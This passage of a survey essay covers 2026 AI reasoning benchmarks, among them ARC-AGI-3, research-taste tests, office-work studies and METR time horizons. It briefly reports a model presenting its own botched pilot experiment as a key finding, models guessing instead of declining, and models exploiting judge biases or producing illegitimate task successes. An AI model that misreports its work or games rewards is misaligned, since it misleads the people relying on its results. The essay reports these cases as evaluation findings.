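Combining methods can help, though the gain may be small. Case and Danger joined AlexNot to NVARC's network and scored 31.53% on the competition's live leaderboard. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) uses a baseline of 28.96% for NVARC's network on the same puzzles, so AlexNot may have added only two or three points. The gain looks larger when compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03%, but that score came from a different set of puzzles.

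### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. By January 2026 the team judged that reaching the competition's target of 85% was mainly a matter of engineering.

On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the leading commercial models. A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score.

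*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running the same open language model, separately write and test programs for a puzzle. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Much of the work went into compressing the model enough to run many agents on four modest graphics processors within 12 hours. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

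### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell. It isn't told what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by experimenting, then use what it has learned on harder levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the system takes a, the system's score for the level is

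(h / a)²

with a cap for systems that are much faster than people. Later levels count for more. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a system after about five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It must therefore have failed to complete most of the levels, since completing them all as slowly as the rules allow would have earned about 4%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly:

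| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only its written notes between moves. The adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the low scores earlier in the year were due to lost memory as well as weak reasoning.

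ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of 55 games. Lowering the reasoning effort to medium reduced the score to 38.6% but raised the cost to $48,090, because the model needed more moves. Open systems also did well under the competition's limits, and the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

### Chollet's case for guided program search

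Chollet has long argued that learning new skills efficiently requires program search guided by a neural network. His argument starts from the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper. A developer can teach a system almost any skill by giving it enough training data, so a high score shows intelligence only if the system reached it with little relevant experience.

Chollet thinks neural networks learn inefficiently because they fit smooth patterns to large numbers of examples. They are therefore good at perception and intuition, but unreliable on new combinations of exact rules. Two or three examples can be enough to identify a short program that expresses such a rule and applies it exactly to any grid. Finding that program is hard, but a network's intuition can guide the search. If a network can narrow 100 possible operations to five at each step, the number of possible five-step programs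 falls from 10 billion to 3,125, although the search will fail if the right operation is missing from the five at any step.

The results give this argument some support. Models without a chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in training data. Many of the best systems write programs and test them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves and use it to plan. This method scored about 99% on the public games, while GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 13.33%. However, the public games are easier than the private ones, and the team used a stronger model to rerun games with low scores and kept the better result.

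General models are the main evidence on the other side. In its standard set-up, ARC Prize gives every model the same brief instructions, with no strategies for these games, and Claude Fable 5.2 still scored 81.2%. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own symbolic shorthand for tracking them. This suggests that Chollet was right about the value of program-like descriptions, but that a model can learn to write and revise them through general training, without designers building a separate program search.

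Chollet and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, which would make reasoning models a form of guided program search. But if every model that reasons in steps counts as program search, the claim that program search is necessary becomes almost impossible to test. The claim about efficiency is easier to defend, because most people need only a few minutes and no special training for one of these games, while GPT-6 Astra's runs cost hundreds of dollars per game, plus the cost of training the model.

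Scaffolds designed for the games may not help on all of them. One such scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation keeps systems with game-specific designs off its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the designer's intelligence.

### Training on similar puzzles

A high score is weaker evidence that a model can learn from a few examples if it has already been trained on thousands of similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful solutions. Keeping the test puzzles private does not prevent this, since a model can learn the usual kinds of rules without seeing the test.

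Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. They tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code that ARC uses. The model had clearly seen ARC material in training, but Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this improved its score.

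*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that further training on real puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's network from 28.96% to 31.72%, while adding synthetic puzzles brought no improvement. NVARC had already used a great many synthetic puzzles, so the network may have had little left to learn from more of them. A larger reasoning model's score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of changes to how the model was run.

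ARC-AGI-3 was partly an attempt to avoid this problem. Only 25 of its games are public, and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics. The scores below 1% at launch suggest that skill at grid puzzles did not carry over to an unfamiliar format, although the loss of memory between moves also lowered the scores. The rise to 99.9% in under six months is harder to interpret because developers' training data is not public. They may have improved their models' general ability to explore and plan, trained them on large numbers of similar games, or both. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Scores from models whose training ended before its release would be the best evidence of how well they learn something new.

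## Reasoning where no checker exists

Research plans, legal arguments and business decisions are hard for symbolic systems and for models trained by reward because there is no answer key to check them against. In an ARC puzzle, an answer can be compared with a hidden grid to see whether it is right.

A shopkeeper deciding whether to open a second shop could use a planner to work out the steps, but only after someone had stated the goal and the effect of every action. The shopkeeper wants both profit and free weekends, but has never decided how much of one to give up for the other. The effects depend on rivals and customers whom nobody can describe exactly. Two sensible advisers would probably define the problem differently, and a planner can't choose between their definitions.

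Reward training needs a reliable signal and many attempts. The shop's results arrive years later and are unreliable, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. If a sound plan succeeds 60% of the time, judging it by one outcome would give the wrong verdict 40% of the time, and the shopkeeper can only try once.

### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They built the test in four steps:

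1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, most of which it had worked out from real proposals.
2. Ten safety researchers, four for each question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. After a limit on how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

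Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, at 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about ten points, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and only narrowly. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026).

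Some of the errors are systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

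Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% from someone misreading the text. The 77% figure applies to pairs the team selected because one researcher had a clear preference. For many of the other pairs, there may be no expert consensus for a model to learn.

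A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, since Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. Even after careful thought, people may be wrong about which experiment would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely models' research proposals match the papers researchers went on to write. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, using only literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compares these with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts judged the models' proposals closest to the real papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in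 no human paper did worst. This is evidence that the models were not finding good directions that people had missed, though experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over reliably to this kind of judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well models chose between two ways of continuing a long task and compared the results with the models' scores for fixing software bugs. Of 11 models, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth at fixing bugs and second at choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth at fixing bugs and tenth at choosing. The correlation was positive, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.89, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

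### Office work and freelance projects

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own work. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI agents three tasks from the job, and the agents failed all three. In a larger study in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and research planning. Each model received about the same context as a new employee would and had one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

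*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met only 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only for errors would have passed the experiment because it ran without crashing.

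In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

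Epoch removes tasks that models can do, so the finding that "no model met the standard on any task" makes models look less capable than they are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 freelance projects, worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good.

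| Reported | Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the earlier rise came from better scaffolding, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes. The index also only partly tests judgement, because a client who commissions a 3D model, for example, has already decided what is worth making, and much of the difficulty lies in producing it.

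Other professional work looks harder. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on a benchmark covering law, finance, chip design and eight other fields. It came out only in November, so it can't yet show a trend.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

People can use unchecked answers more safely if a model admits when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. The rate is

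wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one answers 59% of the remaining 40 wrongly, it will give about 24 wrong answers, so more than a quarter of the answers it gives will be false. If the other answers only 4% of them wrongly, it will give one or two wrong answers.

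Such large differences between leading models suggest that the rate depends heavily on how developers train them. A developer can penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know", as SAT-RL did for logic puzzles, but this requires questions with known answers. Nobody yet knows whether a model that has learned to answer "I don't know" to factual questions will also do so when it can't tell which of two research plans is better.

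### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric breaks one large judgement into many small ones. A grader of a legal memo might check whether it gives the right filing deadline and answers the other side's best argument. Professionals write the tasks for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and each task comes with a rubric. The benchmark's developers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that this may have made them less like real work.

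Rubrics can also supply rewards for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model grade answers to medical questions on each rubric item. Training on these grades improved scores on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, by up to roughly 30% compared with training on a single overall grade.

The rubric items that are easiest to write down and satisfy may not be the ones that matter most. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. A memo can meet nine of ten requirements and still lose the case because of the tenth. Artificial Analysis (2026) tries to reduce this problem in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, by combining rubric scores with direct comparisons of the quality of two pieces of work.

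A model can make those comparisons far more cheaply than a person. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, when comparing two chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the order and length of the answers also influenced its choices. The results on safety proposals show that good agreement on everyday questions doesn't guarantee good agreement on research. Epoch's November study found that models also preferred their own output to better human work. Training a model on rewards from such a judge would reinforce these biases, and the model could learn to exploit them, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness scores.

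### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument, but can often recognise it once an opponent points it out. In theory, a judge who can only check a written argument quickly can settle questions in NP, but with two perfect debaters the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

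Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a practical version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two models that could read it argued for different answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. However, the debaters could quote from a story that contained the answer, and a program checked their quotations against it. There is no such text for a debate about whether an experiment is worth running.

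The safety researchers' discussions also show that argument doesn't always bring experts closer together. Two people can persuade each other of one view while another two settle on the opposite one. Across all confidence levels, agreement between researchers who hadn't talked to each other was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards. It rose only among those with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

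### Formal rules for law and policy

Law consists partly of written rules, so it is a natural subject for symbolic systems. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) turned much of a 1981 statute into rules that a computer could apply. Under one rule, roughly, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent was then a citizen or settled there. From the facts of a case, the program can derive the person's status and list the rules it used. Catala, a programming language for legislation, has had a more practical success. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) report in *Catala* that they found a mistake in the French government's software while translating the country's family benefit rules into the language.

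The difficulty is deciding what the words cover. The same nationality statute requires some applicants to be "of good character", but no rule in it defines the phrase. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example in 1958, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but less clearly to bicycles or toy cars. A solver can apply the ban once someone has decided that a bicycle is a vehicle, but lawyers would be arguing about that very decision.

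A language model can propose an interpretation and leave the deductions to the solver. This at least lets a person see the disputed premise and concentrate on it. The approach works better for company policies, such as a rule that customers may return goods within 30 days, because the company can define its own terms. Amazon Web Services sells a tool of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a policy into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it. The tool can still mistranslate the policy.

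### A lasting gap or a delay

Mathematics gives some reason to think that the lack of a checker only delays progress. Google DeepMind's olympiad systems relied on formal languages in 2024, but a year later models wrote gold-medal proofs in ordinary prose, which human experts graded. The share of freelance projects that the best agent could complete to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Models tend to focus on the question instead of the quality of the proposal, but developers could probably train them out of this. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers.

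Models have not visibly improved at judging safety proposals as they have become more capable. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance in August, although they were among the best models at general agentic tasks, and the November models did no better. Epoch's results are consistent with this. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a record score on Epoch's mathematics index but only tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's own work. However, three months and 92 pairs are too little to establish that progress has stopped.

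Scores have risen fastest on the measure where people can compare finished work with a professional's. Human judgement is slow and expensive, but it is a usable signal, and developers can pay for more of it. For this kind of work, a delay seems the better explanation.

Choosing what to work on is a harder case. If researchers agree only 53% of the time, collecting more of their opinions may add little, and a better signal would have to come from running the experiments. Machine learning experiments that take a few hours could supply many results, but a drug programme or a change in the law may take years to produce one, so models' judgement may lag much longer in those fields. *IdeaTaste* will compare new models with each year's publications, which should give a longer record of progress, though researchers' choices also depend on fashion and funding.

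## Rates of progress and forecasts of a reasoning breakthrough

How long models stay weak at unchecked reasoning depends on how fast they improve, and on whether they improve steadily or through occasional new ideas. Progress in solvers is easier to measure than progress in models, because researchers can run a solver from the 1990s and a modern one on the same problems and the same computer.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

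Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved by three old solvers and three new ones:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

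The newer computer alone added 27 problems and the newer solvers alone added 41. If these gains were additive, the new solvers on the new computer would have solved 121 problems. They solved 191, so about half the total gain came from using the two together, beyond their separate effects. Developers tune modern solvers for modern machines. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one.

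Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. Twenty years of hardware progress did not help his plain backtracking solver, which solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. The same change of computer raised the number solved by his clause-learning solver from 31 to 98.

The team chose problems that at least some old solvers could solve, and a score of 191 out of 200 is too close to the maximum to be a good measure of how much better the new ones are. Recent gains elsewhere in symbolic reasoning look smaller. Levitron, a planner from 2023, solved 22% more problems than the 2011 version of LAMA, and Vampire 5.0 proved slightly fewer theorems in the 2025 contest than the previous version.

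### The length of tasks that models can do

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by how long the tasks that agents can complete would take a person. It pays skilled people to do each task, then fits a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

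GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take, so an experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

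In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test and removed some faulty ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that this shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The changes to the test therefore made a large difference to the implied growth rate, raising it from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have reached that range. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, and many later models have no published figure. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. A model would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 at the recent rate, or in early 2028 at the slower rate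 METR finds over the whole period since 2019. Both dates depend on the trend continuing through a range where METR has few tasks to test it.

### A common scale for benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

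score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty D matches its capability C. If α(C − D) rises steadily from −3 to 0 to 3, the score goes from 5% to 50% to 95%. Steady progress on the common scale can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on a single benchmark.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The scale is useful for comparing models over several years, but its units have no independent meaning, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement in reasoning as a rise from 130 to 140.

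A single number also hides differences between skills. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Claude models did better at programming than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test with images. Anthropic's own index and Epoch's can also show different rates of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while scores at the top of Epoch's depend mainly on mathematics.

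### Better methods and more compute

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to separate better training methods from larger training runs. They assume that

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the gain from more computing power, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimate k at 0.168 and find that b rises by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed to reach a given capability then falls each year by a factor of

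exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A model that needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would need about 10²⁵ the next. This estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone, with no increase in computing power, would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total.

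The share may be higher for recent years. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan's two claims are compatible because researchers need a lot of compute to find out which new methods work.

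"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for what these estimates measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at around tenfold (with a range of 2 to 50) and attributes much of it to better training data. Part of the rest may come from a few ideas whose benefit grows with scale. In one experiment, transformers needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older network design at a small scale, and 26 times less at a scale that used 30 times as much computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes the switch to transformers as a huge gain that grows with scale. If this is right, developers could record large efficiency gains for years without inventing anything new, and slower growth in computing power would also reduce those gains.

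### Whether progress jumped in 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. For three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

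The clearest evidence that reward training caused the jump comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and reward training does not enter into it. Kaplan's article compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
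|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. On Epoch's index, scores rose 18 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, a gain that would have taken three years at the earlier rate. If a breakthrough is an idea that lifts reasoning well above the existing trend, reward training counts as one, at least for tasks that a program can check.

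Some of the evidence is less clear. When Ho and colleagues used software to estimate the date of the speed-up, the result was April 2024, five months before o1. The rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2, and the software reported speed-ups in 38% of simulations that contained none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the corresponding change in METR's time horizons to October 2024 and puts its size at only 40%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both measures may share a flaw, because people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do.

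Epoch's fourth measure showed no speed-up. It uses WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks in which a model has only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can easily reward correct answers, so progress in research judgement or legal reasoning may not have sped up at the same time.

The effect of chain-of-thought prompting on these trends is harder to see, because the indexes include very few models from before 2022. It may have mattered most as preparation for reward training, which needs a model that already writes out steps, some of which lead to correct answers.

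One argument for expecting a slowdown is that a jump of this kind is hard to repeat. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of computing power on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning 99-fold only doubles the total, but a second 99-fold increase would multiply the total by 50. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown had not appeared in Epoch's index by the middle of 2026, though it may have been hidden by pretraining, which began to improve quickly that year.

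### The record of forecasts

People have forecast advances in machine reasoning both much too early and much too late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The program EQP produced its proof about Robbins algebras 38 years after that prediction.

The best-known recent error was instead to underestimate progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to the level forecast for 2025. The dataset's creators had expected that relying on larger models alone would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical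 reasoning and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Minerva was a large language model trained further on mathematical text, and it used chains of thought and majority voting, with no symbolic solver.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, compared forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad in early 2022. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Google's and OpenAI's models reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought it unlikely. Since his probability was only about twice Christiano's, the result is weak evidence about which of them is right about AI in general.

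The IMO Grand Challenge shows that specialists expected AI to reach a gold medal through formal proofs. Daniel Selsam, Leonardo de Moura, Kevin Buzzard and others set the challenge in 2019, asking for an AI that could win gold by reading the problems in Lean and answering with Lean proofs. They chose this format so that a program could grade the answers. By 2025 this route worked, since Harmonic's Lean system solved as many problems as Google's and OpenAI's models, which wrote their proofs in prose. But the prose models also worked, and they did not need anyone to translate the problems into Lean.

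Extrapolating a broad trend has worked better than forecasting a particular test. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected growth of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points a year on Epoch's index. That implies a rise of 11 points between GPT-5, in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5, ten months later, and the actual rise was 12.5. However, the projection did not indicate that models at this level would start settling famous open problems. Yudkowsky made a similar point about OpenAI's loss figures, writing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

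### The case that present methods are enough

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the most direct argument that developers can continue with their current approach. He holds that most of the techniques around a model merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, better prediction should improve everything built on it, including reward training and scaffolding.

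OpenAI published the losses of its own models to support this. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line to the figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in just over five months.

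Anthropic's figures show the same trend. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has much lower loss than the company's earlier models and is significantly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

The evidence for the acceleration comes from few measurements. OpenAI tested 13 models on a small collection of code from its own codebase. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the test itself produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. The loss barely changed in the years when reasoning improved most, so better prediction cannot fully explain the improvement.

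The 2026 proofs are better evidence for Pachocki's side. Models that learned from text and then from rewards settled problems that many people had expected to require a different kind of system. But the methods have kept changing. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, "present methods" in 2028 will include many changes that nobody has made yet. The claim is only that none of these changes will need to be a fundamentally different approach.

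### World models and symbols

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun agree that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would happen if they changed. They disagree about what a world model should be made of.

Marcus regards combining neural networks with symbolic code as only the first step in a longer programme. His 2020 article, *The Next Decade in AI*, also calls for large stores of explicit knowledge, better reasoning over them, and models of the situation that a system can inspect and update. For instance, a model's record of a chess game should contain the position of every piece, so that illegal moves are impossible rather than just rare.

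The Riemann proof relied on an expert's guidance and a formal checker, so it fits Marcus's view better than the Erdős unit distance result, which needed no symbolic checker. His case is strongest outside mathematics. Lean records exactly what a proof has established, but nobody has built an equivalent for a company's finances or a patient's illness.

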